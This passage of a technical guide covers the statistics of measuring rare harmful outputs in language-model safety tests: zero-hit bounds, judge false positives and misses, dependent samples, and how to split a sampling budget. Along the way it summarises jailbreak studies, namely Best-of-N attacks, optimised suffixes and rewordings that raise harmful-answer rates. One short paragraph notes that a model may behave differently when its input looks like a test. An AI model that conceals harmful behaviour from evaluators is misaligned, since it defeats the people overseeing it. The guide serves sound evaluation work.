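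Whether a prior is uniform also depends on the scale. Agresti recounts in lecture slides that the statistician R. A. Fisher challenged uniform priors because the choice of scale changes the result. For rare outputs, a natural alternative is a prior that gives equal weight to each factor of ten. If it runs from one in a billion up to 1, then 10,000 samples with no hits give a 95% limit of about 0.00005. If it starts at one in a million, the limit is about 0.0001. Changing the starting point roughly doubles the limit, even though 10,000 samples are too few to measure probabilities that low.

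A prior may also put some weight on p being exactly zero. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024), in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, trace this idea to Jeffreys more than a century ago and propose a new version. The simplest version puts half the weight on zero and spreads the other half uniformly from 0 to 1. Ten thousand samples with no hits then raise the probability that p is exactly zero to 99.99%. For a language model sampled at temperature 1 from its full vocabulary, this prior is wrong whenever some possible text would count as a hit, because every text within the length limit has a positive probability. The prior is more reasonable if the software discards the least likely tokens before each draw, which can make some outputs impossible.

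The zero-count bound is therefore the better main figure to report for a safety test. A Bayesian result is a useful addition when someone has to make a prediction or decision, if the evaluator chose the prior before sampling and states it.

### Why the bound is not an estimate

Of the values of p that the bound allows, 3/k fits the data worst. A query with p = 3/k gives no hits in k samples 5% of the time, and one with a tenth of that probability gives none 74% of the time. The bound also falls as k grows, although p stays the same. For the goblin query from the first section, with p = 0.0000239, the bound is about 125 times the true value after 1,000 samples with no hits, and about 12.5 times after 10,000. Eypasch and colleagues make the same point about surgery, where a small series of operations has a higher bound than a large one, but this doesn't mean the operations were more dangerous.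 Ranking models by their zero-count bounds can likewise amount to ranking them by how many samples each one received.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism of the rule of three compounds when people combine probabilities. If an evaluator checks the same k outputs for ten behaviours and finds none of them, adding the ten separate bounds gives 30/k. But the number of outputs showing any of the ten behaviours is also zero, so the correct bound on the probability that an output shows at least one of them is still 3/k.

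Even for a single event, a high value for p isn't always the cautious choice. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate, and the programme had recorded no false positives before her test. Using the rule-of-three bound as the rate put her chance at about 2%. Winkler and colleagues' own prior gave about 5%, and a rate of zero would have made the diagnosis certain. The supposedly conservative bound gave the most reassuring answer because a positive result is weaker evidence of the disorder when false positives are more common.

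The rule of three also doesn't limit the number of hits in a second run of the same size. If p were 3/k, another k samples would give three hits on average, but four or more 35% of the time. Tuyl and his co-authors reject this use of the rule in their 2009 paper and suggest a rule of four instead. With a uniform prior and large k, the chance of at most three hits in the second run is 93.75%, and the chance of at most four is 96.9%. The chance of at least one hit is 50% with the same prior and 29% with the Jeffreys prior.

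Some calculations need a single non-zero value for p. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, choose the value at which the probability of no hits in k samples is about two-thirds, because this minimizes the worst-case error of their method. Their estimate is roughly 1/(2.5k), and they point out that 3/k is more than seven times higher. Setting the probability of no hits to one half gives 0.69/k, and the uniform prior's mean is about 1/k. All of these are constants divided by k, so for queries with no hits they depend only on the number of samples.

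### When the first hit arrives

One hit in 10,000 samples raises the estimate h/k from 0 to 0.0001. The one-sided 95% upper bound rises proportionally less, from 0.0003 to 0.00047. The hit changes the lower end of the range more, because p can't be zero if the judge is right.

Cook, in *First time seeing a rare event*, compares the rule-of-three interval for no hits, 0 to 3/N, with a Jeffreys interval of 0.1/N to 4.7/N when the first hit comes on the Nth observation. He concludes that the hit makes the interval about 50% wider, but the two intervals come from different methods. Using the two-sided Jeffreys interval in both cases, the hit nearly doubles the upper end, from about 2.5/N to 4.7/N.

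The bound also depends on the sampling plan. If the evaluator planned to draw N samples regardless of the results, one hit gives an upper bound of 4.7/N. If the evaluator planned to stop at the first hit and it came on sample N, the bound is 3/(N − 1), because only the N − 1 misses before the hit limit how large p could be. If a run reaches its planned maximum of k samples without a hit, the bound is 3/k under either plan.

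### What studies do with zeros

Researchers often summarise hit probabilities by averaging their logarithms, so that a query with p = 0.1 doesn't dominate one with p = 0.0001. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so they must first decide how to treat queries with no hits. The table shows several treatments applied to four queries with 10,000 samples each and 100, 10, 1 and 0 hits. For each treatment, it gives the average logarithm and the probability that average converts back to.

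| Treatment of the zero count | Average of log₁₀ p | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Record 0 | minus infinity | 0 |
| Drop the query | −3.00 | 0.0010 |
| Use the bound, 0.0003 | −3.13 | 0.00074 |
| Add one hit and one miss to every query | −3.16 | 0.00069 |
| Use half a hit, 0.00005 | −3.33 | 0.00047 |
| Set a floor of 0.000001 | −3.75 | 0.00018 |
| Set a floor of 0.000000001 | −4.50 | 0.00003 |

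The non-zero results differ by a factor of more than 30, although the data are the same. The plain average of the four hit rates varies much less. It is 0.00278 with the zero recorded as 0 and 0.00285 with the bound in its place. Dropping the query changes it more, to 0.0037. Recording 0 is right for a plain average, because h/k equals the true hit rate on average.

Dropping queries with no hits can make a safer model look worse. If a new version of the model has no hits on the third query either, dropping both queries raises the average logarithm from −3 to −2.5, which roughly triples the summary probability. Replacing each zero with a floor of 0.000001 moves the result in the right direction but gives a single hit too much influence. Losing the third query's only hit cuts the summary probability by a factor of about three, even though a query with p = 0.0001 would have no hits in 37% of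 runs by chance.

Angell and colleagues use both methods when they test a faster estimator, described in a later section, against direct sampling. They compute reference values from 10,000 direct samples per query, exclude queries whose reference value is zero, and raise any other estimate below 0.000001 to that floor. For Olmo-3-7B, the exclusion leaves about 56 of the 313 queries. It also biases the remaining reference values, because a query with p = 0.00001 stays in the comparison only if it produces a hit. Its reference value is then at least 0.0001, which is ten times too high, so an accurate estimate from the faster method will look too low. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the reference values are noisy for very rare behaviours, but after the exclusion these values are mostly too high.

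The researchers' choice of floor also affects the comparison, because it partly determines how badly direct sampling appears to perform with few samples. For a query with p = 0.001, 100 direct samples contain no hits 90% of the time. The floor of one in a million then makes the estimate 1,000 times too low, and a floor of one in a billion would make it a million times too low.

The same paper also reports an estimate of 0.0 in a table of requests and their rewrites, for Qwen2.5-7B on a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. One rewording of that request has an estimated hit probability of 0.14. The table's estimates come from reweighted samples of an altered model, so the 3/k rule doesn't apply, and without an error bar readers can't tell how small the first probability might be.

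Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with histograms in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They drew about four million completions from TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, and grouped them into bins by reading difficulty. Many bins at the extremes were empty. They wanted to plot the error in each bin as a fraction of its height, which is impossible when the height is zero, so they plotted empty bins both at half the height of the smallest non-empty bin and at the height estimated by a reweighting method.

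The first choice limits how large direct sampling's relative error can appear. If the bins are equally wide and the smallest non-empty bin holds one completion, half that bin's height corresponds to half a completion. The error, taken as half the width of a 96% Wilson interval, is then about four times the assigned height in every empty bin, however rare its contents are. The second choice has no such limit, but it relies on the reweighting method that the plot is meant to assess. Showing both lets readers see how much the results depend on the choice.

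Adding pseudo-counts, meaning imaginary hits and misses, lets one formula apply to every query. Breitung and Maes object to the common practice of replacing zero failures with one, because it gives a flawless record almost the same estimate as a record with one failure. This happens because the replacement changes only the zeros. Their own estimate for zero failures, 1/(k + 2), is also close to 1/k, but the same formula gives 2/(k + 2) for one failure, so a flawless record still gets half the estimate of a record with one failure.

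Pseudo-counts work badly when queries have different numbers of samples. Adding one hit and one miss gives an estimated probability of 0.0098 for a query with no hits in 100 samples and 0.0011 for one with ten hits in 10,000. The query with no hits appears about nine times as likely to produce the output because the evaluator sampled it less.

### A recommended form of report

For each query with no hits, the report should give the number of hits, the number of samples, and the one-sided exact bound with its confidence level, along with the judge and sampling settings. For one of the Olmo-3-7B queries, this could read: "We found no hits in 10,000 samples at temperature 1 (StrongREJECT judge, threshold 0.75), so the hit probability is at most 0.0003 at 95% confidence." Readers can use the two counts to calculate a bound at another confidence level or apply their own prior, which they couldn't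 do from an entry of "0%" or "0.000001".

Plain averages should include zero counts as 0. For a summary on a logarithmic scale, the median is safer than the mean because it doesn't depend on how zeros are treated, as long as they stay in the data and make up less than half of it. If the mean of the logarithms is needed, the evaluator should give every query the same number of samples and apply one formula, such as (h + 0.5)/(k + 1), to all of them. The evaluator should also report how many queries had no hits and how much the result changes under a second formula.

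## Judge errors and other ways a count misleads

The calculations so far assume that the judge is always right. This holds for the goblin queries, because code can reliably detect whether a string is present. But a judge of harmful content makes mistakes, and when hits are rare, the mistakes can outnumber the hits. In this section, a *true hit* is an output that careful human readers would count as showing the behaviour, p is the probability of a true hit, and a *flag* is a judge's verdict that an output is a hit.

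### The floor under a measurement

A judge's *sensitivity*, s, is the chance that it flags a true hit. Its *false-positive rate*, f, is the chance that it flags a clean output. On average, the share of outputs that the judge flags is

r = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose p is 0.0001 and the judge catches 90% of true hits but wrongly flags 0.1% of clean outputs. In a million outputs, the judge flags about 90 of 100 true hits and about 1,000 of 999,900 clean outputs. The evaluator reports a rate of about 0.0011, which is 11 times too high, and about 92% of the flags are false. If the developer then makes the behaviour ten times rarer, the reported rate falls only from 0.00109 to 0.00101. If the behaviour disappears, the reported rate is still 0.00100.

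*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of content. A judge that catches 90% of hits lowers the count by 10% however rare the hits are, but false positives inflate it by roughly f/p, the false positive rate divided by the true rate of hits, which grows without limit as hits become rarer. The Pinterest team therefore tunes its judge mainly to avoid false positives.

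Counting the queries with at least one flag makes the problem worse. With f = 0.001, a query that never produces a true hit still has a 99.995% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises this objection to Best-of-N, an attack that can try up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge and the lowest after an adjustment for false flags.

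### How often judges err

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) ran eight judges on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models. The requests were harmful and ended in a string of characters optimised to stop the model from refusing. One of the researchers labelled every answer under a written criterion and found 48 true hits. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

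| Judge | True hits missed (of 48) | Clean outputs flagged (of 992) | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 85% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 67% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o, two-way, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 79% | 1.2% |
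| GPT-4o, scale, criteria | 7 | 24 | 85% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o, two-way, criteria | 9 | 8 | 81% | 0.8% |

The lowest false-positive rate in the table is still 60 times a hit probability of one in 10,000. A single person provided the labels, and some of the judges' disagreements with them are about what counts as harm. Others are plain errors. For example, OpenAI Moderation, which saw only the answer, flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

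These rates don't carry over from one set of outputs to another. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested the same HarmBench classifier on 596 human-labeled outputs and found a sensitivity of 97%, compared with 56% in the table. The published precision and accuracy imply that about 45% of those outputs were true hits and that the classifier flagged about 16% of the clean ones. Three general-purpose language models judging the same outputs had sensitivities of 6%, 17% and 65%.

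f can also be far lower. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers per query from Olmo-3-7B, and their judge flagged none of the answers for 82% of the queries. If f were the same for every query, it could not be much above one in 50,000, since a higher rate would have produced flags on more queries. But plain refusals are probably easy to judge, and most errors probably fall on the few queries whose answers are ambiguous. One or two flags among a query's 10,000 answers may therefore still be judge errors.

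*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports judges performing close to chance, based on 6,642 human labels. But people labelled only outputs that a first judge had flagged, so the easy refusals were missing. The result is a reason for caution about relying on one model to check another's flags, but it is weak evidence about the error rate across all outputs.

Some judges fail because they refuse to answer. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of judges on human-rights violations, the model Fanar missed at least 14 violations for every false flag when given no worked examples. Its safety filter had disproportionately refused to judge the violating cases. An evaluator should send such refusals to a person, because recording them as clean leaves hits out of the count.

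### The correction and its uncertainty

Solving the equation for r gives an estimate of p:

p = (r − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. In the example, (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) gives back 0.0001. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

The difficulty is that the evaluator has to estimate f and s from outputs that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate. With c labelled clean outputs and d labelled true hits, it is

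[ r(1 − r)/k + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/c + p² s(1 − s)/d ] / (s − f)².

Suppose the evaluator draws a million samples and has labels for 10,000 clean outputs and 100 true hits. The standard error is then 0.00035, or 3.5 times p, and the middle term accounts for 99% of the variance. Drawing more samples barely helps, because f is uncertain. The judge is expected to flag ten of the 10,000 clean outputs but could easily flag 7 or 13. Reducing the standard error to p would take about 125,000 labelled clean outputs. Reducing it to a tenth of p would take more than 12 million, and a larger k.

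Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (2020) that the correction often gives negative estimates. In this example it would do so more than a third of the time. The correction is also unstable when s is only slightly larger than f, because the denominator is then close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

A survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, ran into this problem in 2020. According to *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020), the team first checked the test on 371 samples known to be negative, and 3 came out positive. That result is compatible with a false-positive rate from about 0.2% to 2.3%, a range too wide to separate true positives from false ones. The team then added 2,953 more negative samples, which narrowed the range to about 0.3% to 0.8%. Adding samples was workable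 for a disease affecting a few people in a hundred, but it would not be for an output that occurs once in 10,000.

### Reread the flags, audit the rest

When hits are rare, the flagged outputs are few enough for people to read. In the example, they would read about 1,090 outputs out of a million, reject the 1,000 false flags and confirm 90 hits, giving a rate of 0.00009. False positives then no longer affect the estimate, but it is still 10% too low because the judge missed 10% of the hits. Similarly, *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a study of polio surveillance in Nigeria, can assume no false positives because health workers follow up every positive result until they have confirmed it.

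People should do the rereading, because a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which several judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong.

There are too many unflagged outputs to read, so the evaluator has to audit a sample. In the example, the unflagged outputs contain only ten missed hits, about one in 100,000. If the evaluator checks 3,000 at random and finds no hits, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that missed hits make up less than 0.1% of the unflagged outputs, a limit ten times p. Such an audit can reveal that a judge is missing hits on a large scale, but it can't confirm a sensitivity of 90%.

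The audit works better if the evaluator first sorts the unflagged outputs by the judge's score. With the judge that Angell and colleagues used, answers scoring 0.5 fall just short of a flag, and people could read all of them, along with a random sample of those scoring 0 or 0.25. The estimate is then

p ≈ (confirmed hits + sum over unflagged groups of group size × share of hits in its audit) / k.

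*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the same kind of estimator to measure the accuracy of model answers. Within each group, the outputs to read must be chosen at random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with biased judges and with judges that failed together. The method's error guarantee held because it depends on the random audits, not on the judges' accuracy.

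The evaluator can also measure s directly by running the judge on known hits. These must come from a source other than the judge's own flags, such as human testers, because a judge will appear to catch every hit in a set it selected.

### A clean run with an imperfect judge

When the judge raises no flags, false positives do no harm, because they can only add flags. Missed hits do matter. A sampled output is a hit that the judge catches with probability s × p, so the chance of catching none in k samples is (1 − s × p)^k. Setting this to 5% gives a zero-count bound of

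p ≤ about 3/(ks).

For 10,000 samples, the bound is 0.0003 with a perfect judge, 0.00033 with s = 0.9, and 0.0017 with s = 0.174, the middle value for the three general-purpose judges above. The same bound applies if the judge flags some outputs and people reject every flag. Veterinarians use this reasoning to show that a herd is free of disease, and the methods listed in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* all allow for tests that miss some infected animals.

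Since s is an estimate, a cautious evaluator will use its lower confidence limit. If the judge catches 45 of 50 known hits, the one-sided 95% lower limit on s is about 0.80, and the bound becomes 3.75/k. Each of the two limits can be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined confidence is at least 90%.

If s is zero, a run with no flags gives no information about the rate, and the correction formula can't recover one. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check on a food-ordering assistant that passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that scored them wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed never used its scores. This was a small study by one company of its own product, but it is easy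 to test for the same fault by putting a few known hits through the whole pipeline and checking whether they reach the final count.

### Samples that are not independent

A cache that returns stored answers reduces the number of independent samples. To check for one, the evaluator can look for unusually fast responses and for long answers that match word for word at temperature 1. Short refusals repeat by chance, so deleting every duplicate would remove common answers and inflate the estimate of p.

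Shared seeds have the same effect. A seed is the number that starts the software's random-number generator, and with the same seed and settings the software may draw the same outputs again. An evaluator who runs ten batches of 1,000 samples, all starting from seed 42, may have only 1,000 independent samples. The zero-count bound is then 0.003 rather than 0.0003. The evaluator can check for this by recording the seed of every request and comparing the batches for matching sequences of outputs.

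Samples can also be partly dependent, for example if the evaluator saves money by generating one opening and sampling 100 continuations from it. The veterinary guide gives the usual adjustment for animals from the same herd, the *design effect*:

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ,

where b is the number of samples per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With b = 100 and ρ = 0.05, D is 5.95, so 10,000 outputs carry about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. With no hits, the data give no estimate of ρ. The safe course is then to count each opening as one sample.

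### Samples from a different system

Independent samples can still come from the wrong distribution. Temperature is the simplest example, because lowering it makes unlikely tokens much rarer. If only two tokens are possible and one has a probability of one in 10,000 at temperature 1, its probability at temperature 0.7 is about one in 520,000.

Temperature's effect on whole answers is less predictable. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models at four temperatures, with five seeds each. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests whose verdict changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. But the rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. An evaluator should therefore sample at the deployed temperature, or at several if users can choose. To check an existing test,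 the evaluator can take a few queries that often produced hits, rerun them at the deployed setting, and compare the hit rates.

Truncated sampling keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, for instance those that together make up 95% of the probability. This rules out some hits and can make others more likely, since the remaining tokens share the discarded probability. A test with truncation may therefore find no instances of a behaviour that occurs in a deployment without it. The evaluator should set the truncation options explicitly instead of relying on defaults. If the service returns log-probabilities, the evaluator can also check whether any sampled token falls outside the expected cut-off.

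Providers may change a model without telling users. If the model changes halfway through a run of 10,000 samples in which the output never appears, only the last 5,000 count towards the current version's bound, which is 0.0006. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They detected 9 likely changes across 14 services at Fireworks and 11 across 71 at Chutes. Their check sends the letter "x", requests one token, and compares the average log-probabilities at different times. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year. For services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a test that compares outputs.

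Filters that block harmful inputs or outputs may run in the test, the deployed product, or both. The evaluator can check by sending the same known-bad queries through the test setup and the product and logging which component blocked each one. Reports should state whether p refers to the model alone or to what users see. Multiplying the model's p by a filter's average miss rate can underestimate how often users see harmful outputs, because the filter may miss this query's outputs more often than average. If the filter and the judge are the same classifier, the filter removes every output the judge would have flagged, so the count is zero whatever the true rate.

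A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. If it gives harmful answers only when nothing in the input looks like a test, more samples of an artificial query won't reveal them, and the zero-count bound applies only to behaviour under test. Replaying recent user conversations, as OpenAI does, makes the inputs more realistic, but the evaluator still has to check that nothing else in the setup reveals the test.

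## Dividing a budget between more queries and more samples

A safety test covers many queries, so the evaluator has to divide a budget of m × k samples between more queries (m) and more samples per query (k). The best division for estimating the average hit probability is poor for finding the worst query.

### Estimating the average

Suppose the evaluator draws m queries at random from a population in which p varies. The fraction h/k for a query then varies for two reasons. Some queries have a higher p than others, which contributes a variance of Var(p). The k outputs are also a random sample, which contributes p(1 − p)/k for a given query, or E[p(1 − p)]/k on average. The two contributions add, and averaging over m independent queries divides their sum by m:

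variance of the estimated average = (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/k) / m.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this formula for benchmark scores and applies it to a benchmark where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Answering every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two-thirds, because repetition does not reduce Var(p). Doubling the number of questions instead halves the variance with the same number of answers.

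With a fixed total of B samples, m is B/k, and the formula becomes

variance = (k × Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]) / B.

This can only rise with k. When new queries cost nothing, the evaluator should therefore draw one output from each of B queries. The variance is then μ(1 − μ)/B, where μ is the average hit probability. Drawing k outputs per query multiplies it by

1 + (k − 1) × ρ, where ρ = Var(p) / (μ(1 − μ)).

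This is the design effect from the previous section, with each query as a group. For rare behaviours ρ can be tiny, in which case repeating queries raises the variance only slightly. If the three goblin queries were the whole population, ρ would be about 0.0004, and even 1,000 samples per query would raise the variance by only 38%. If every query has p = 0 or p = 1, ρ is 1 and repeat samples add no information.

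Miller also warns against calculating the standard error as if all the outputs were independent. The evaluator should first work out h/k for each query and then calculate the standard error from those m fractions.

### When new queries are expensive

A new query can cost far more than another sample, for example when an expert has to write it. If each query costs c_q and each sample costs c_s, the total cost is m × (c_q + k × c_s). For a fixed total cost, the variance is smallest at

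k = √( (c_q / c_s) × (1 − ρ) / ρ ).

*Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) uses this formula to decide how many women to interview in each area of a national survey. Adding an area costs about 20 times as much as adding an interview, and ρ averages 0.06, so the best number is about 18 women per area.

For a language model with ρ = 0.05, the best k is about 4 if a query costs the same as a sample, and 44 if it costs 100 times as much. At the earlier price of $84 per million samples, the best k is about 475 if a query costs $1 to write. The evaluator has to guess ρ, but a rough guess is good enough because halving or doubling k from its best value of 44 raises the variance by only about 10%.

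Sometimes there are no new queries to add. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a budget among questions, wordings and repeats on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Differences between questions account for about 80% of the variance, so the budget goes first to more questions and then to new wordings. A strategy that only added questions stopped improving once it had used all the available ones.

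Repeats help more when comparing two models on the same queries. Queries that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation between queries cancels. Wang (2025) made such comparisons across many benchmarks in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the randomness of the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. In one comparison of two training runs on a coding benchmark, it contributed about six times as much, measured in standard errors. Averaging 36 answers per question would have cut the total error to about a quarter. Those benchmarks measure accuracy, where correct and incorrect answers are both common, so the ratios may not carry over to rare outputs.

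### Finding the worst query

You can't measure how p varies between queries from one output per query, as the two sets of a million queries in the first section showed. You need at least two. With two, the chance that both are hits is E[p²], which equals Var(p) + μ².

Suppose one query in 1,000 is bad, with p = 0.1, and the rest have p = 0.0001. The average is about 0.0002, and the bad queries account for half of it. The table shows four ways to divide 100,000 samples among queries, with standard errors as percentages of the quantity being estimated.

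| Samples per query | Queries | Standard error of the average | Chance that a bad query shows two or more hits | Standard error of a bad query's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 22% | 0% | cannot be estimated |
| 10 | 10,000 | 27% | 93% | 95% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 55% | 63% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 159% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The first row is best for estimating the average. It yields about 20 hits, roughly ten from bad queries and ten from ordinary ones, but the evaluator can't tell which are which. Ten samples per query will probably reveal a bad query but are too few to estimate its p well. A hundred samples per query are enough to estimate p reasonably well, but there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 queries is bad. With 1,000 samples per query, the evaluator could measure a bad query's p precisely, but the set will probably not contain a bad query.

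The number of samples per query, k, has to be at least a few times 1/p, where p is the smallest probability of the output that would count as bad. The rest of the budget should go on more queries. If a probability of 0.001 counts as bad, k must be several thousand, so 100,000 samples cover only a few dozen queries.

Financial risk models pose a similar problem, called nested simulation, in which each of many market scenarios needs its own set of simulated outcomes. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) cites a general result that, as the budget B grows, the number of scenarios should grow as B^(2/3) and the number of samples in each as B^(1/3). For 100,000 samples, this suggests about 2,150 queries with 46 samples each. But the result leaves out constant factors, which are large for rare events. If p = 0.0001, for example, 46 samples will almost never contain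 a hit. The result is therefore more useful for deciding how to increase the number of samples per query as the budget grows than for choosing the initial number.

### How much the wording matters

Even a precise estimate of one query's hit probability may be a poor guide to the hit probability of the same request in other words. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, none meant to trick the model being tested. (Grok-3 refused to reword the other four requests in the set.) They then estimated the hit probability of all 7,725 rewordings by reweighting samples from an altered model, a method covered in a later section.

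Rewording often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated hit probability rose from about one in a million in the original wording to 0.19 in the most harmful rewording. The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so the researchers checked the worst rewordings by drawing new outputs directly from the models. The table gives the share of 100 requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 100 outputs.

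| Model | Original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The difference is therefore real, but it is between one wording and the worst of 25. It shows what a persistent user could gain by trying many wordings, and a typical rewording would change less. Some rewordings also changed the meaning of the request, which may explain part of the difference. For instance, one user admitted wanting to trick a shop into a refund, and the reworded version was a milder question about disputing a charge.

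Measuring a p of 0.0001 with a 10% standard error takes a million samples. Split evenly among 12 wordings with that same p, those samples would measure each p to within a factor of two. If users choose their own words, the 12 rough estimates are much more useful, because p can differ between wordings by far more than a factor of two. The precise estimate is worth the extra samples when the wording is fixed, for example when a company's software sends the same query every time.

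However, rewordings of one request are not independent queries. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies the design effect to benchmarks whose problems come in related groups, such as SWE-bench, which takes all its coding tasks from 12 software projects. Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error on a reading benchmark with many questions per passage. The 7,725 rewordings likewise come from only 309 requests, so an evaluator should treat the rewordings of each request as one group when calculating the standard error of the overall average.

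### Spending samples where they can change the answer

Equal sampling wastes much of the budget on queries whose results are already clear enough. Adaptive allocation avoids some of that waste:

1. Draw a small, equal number of outputs from every query.
2. Work out for which queries more samples could change the answer.
3. Spend most of the remaining budget on those queries, but keep some for queries that have shown no hits.
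4. Estimate p from the new samples.

The second step depends on the aim. To find the worst query, the evaluator concentrates on the queries with the highest hit rates so far. To estimate what share of queries have p above 0.01, they concentrate on those near 0.01. After 500 samples, p is probably below 0.01 for a query with no hits and above it for one with 15, but it could be on either side for one with five. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) mentions a similar scheme for estimating how often financial losses exceed a threshold.

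The best way to divide samples among a fixed set of queries when estimating their average is Neyman allocation, which gives each query samples in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of a single output. With one bad query (p = 0.1), 999 ordinary ones (p = 0.0001) and 100,000 samples, the bad query gets about 2,900 samples instead of the 100 it would get from an equal split, and the variance of the estimate falls by 44%.

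That calculation assumes the evaluator knows every p. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes estimating the standard deviations in a first round and then dividing the remaining budget in proportion to them. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that this method can be less efficient than equal shares when the first round is small, and can fail severely when the data are sparse.

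Hits are so rare that if the first round draws ten outputs from each of those 1,000 queries, nearly all the ordinary queries have none. Their estimated standard deviation is then zero, so they get no more samples and stay in the average as zeros. The bad query also has no hits 35% of the time. Averaged over many repetitions, the procedure's estimate is only about a third of the true average.

Giving every query a minimum number of further samples prevents this. The evaluator can also calculate the standard deviations from (h + 0.5)/(k + 1) instead of h/k. A query with one hit in ten samples then gets about 1.6 times as many further samples as a query with none. If the budget is too small to continue with every query that had no hits, the evaluator can continue with a random tenth of them and count each one ten times in the average. The next section covers survival analysis, another way to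 set the number of samples for each query.

Jones and colleagues used a simpler schedule when they tested Claude 3.5 Haiku for instructions on making dangerous substances. For each query-writing prompt, they first drew 10 outputs from each of 100 queries. They continued only where no query had a hit rate of 0.5 or more, since a developer would not need a forecast for behaviour that was already common. They then drew 100 outputs per query. If fewer than ten queries for a substance had any hits after that, they drew 500 per query, because their forecasts of larger deployments use the ten highest hit probabilities.

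For 10,000 queries, sampling 500 outputs each instead of 100 raises the total from one million to five million. The rule applies to whole substances, so unpromising queries get as many samples as promising ones. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by stopping early on queries unlikely to rank among the highest.

The screening round is also noisy. If ten of the 100 queries have p = 0.3, there is an 80% chance that at least one of them will produce five or more hits in ten outputs. The schedule would then drop the substance even if no query had a true p of 0.5.

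### Why selected queries look worse than they are

Choosing queries by their observed hit rates creates selection bias. Suppose 1,000 queries all have p = 0.01, and the evaluator draws 100 outputs from each. The average query will have one hit, but the highest count will almost certainly be at least five. If the evaluator reports that query's hit rate as the worst-query probability, the estimate will be 5% or 6% when the true value is 1%.

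The problem gets worse as k falls. With 10,000 queries at p = 0.0001 and k = 10 samples each, about ten queries will produce at least one hit. Each of those will have an observed rate of at least 0.1, which is a thousand times the true value.

The evaluator can remove this bias by using the first round only to choose queries, then drawing new outputs from the chosen queries and calculating h/k from those alone. In the example with p = 0.01, another 100 outputs from the query that looked worst will contain one hit on average. Combining the two rounds would keep part of the bias, because the lucky hits that led to the choice would still count.

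The fresh estimate is right on average for the chosen query, but that query may not be the worst in the set, so on average the estimate equals or understates the worst-query probability. If the evaluator takes fresh samples from several candidates and again reports the highest rate, a smaller selection bias returns, and removing it takes a final round of fresh samples from the winner alone.

### Concentrating on inputs that fail

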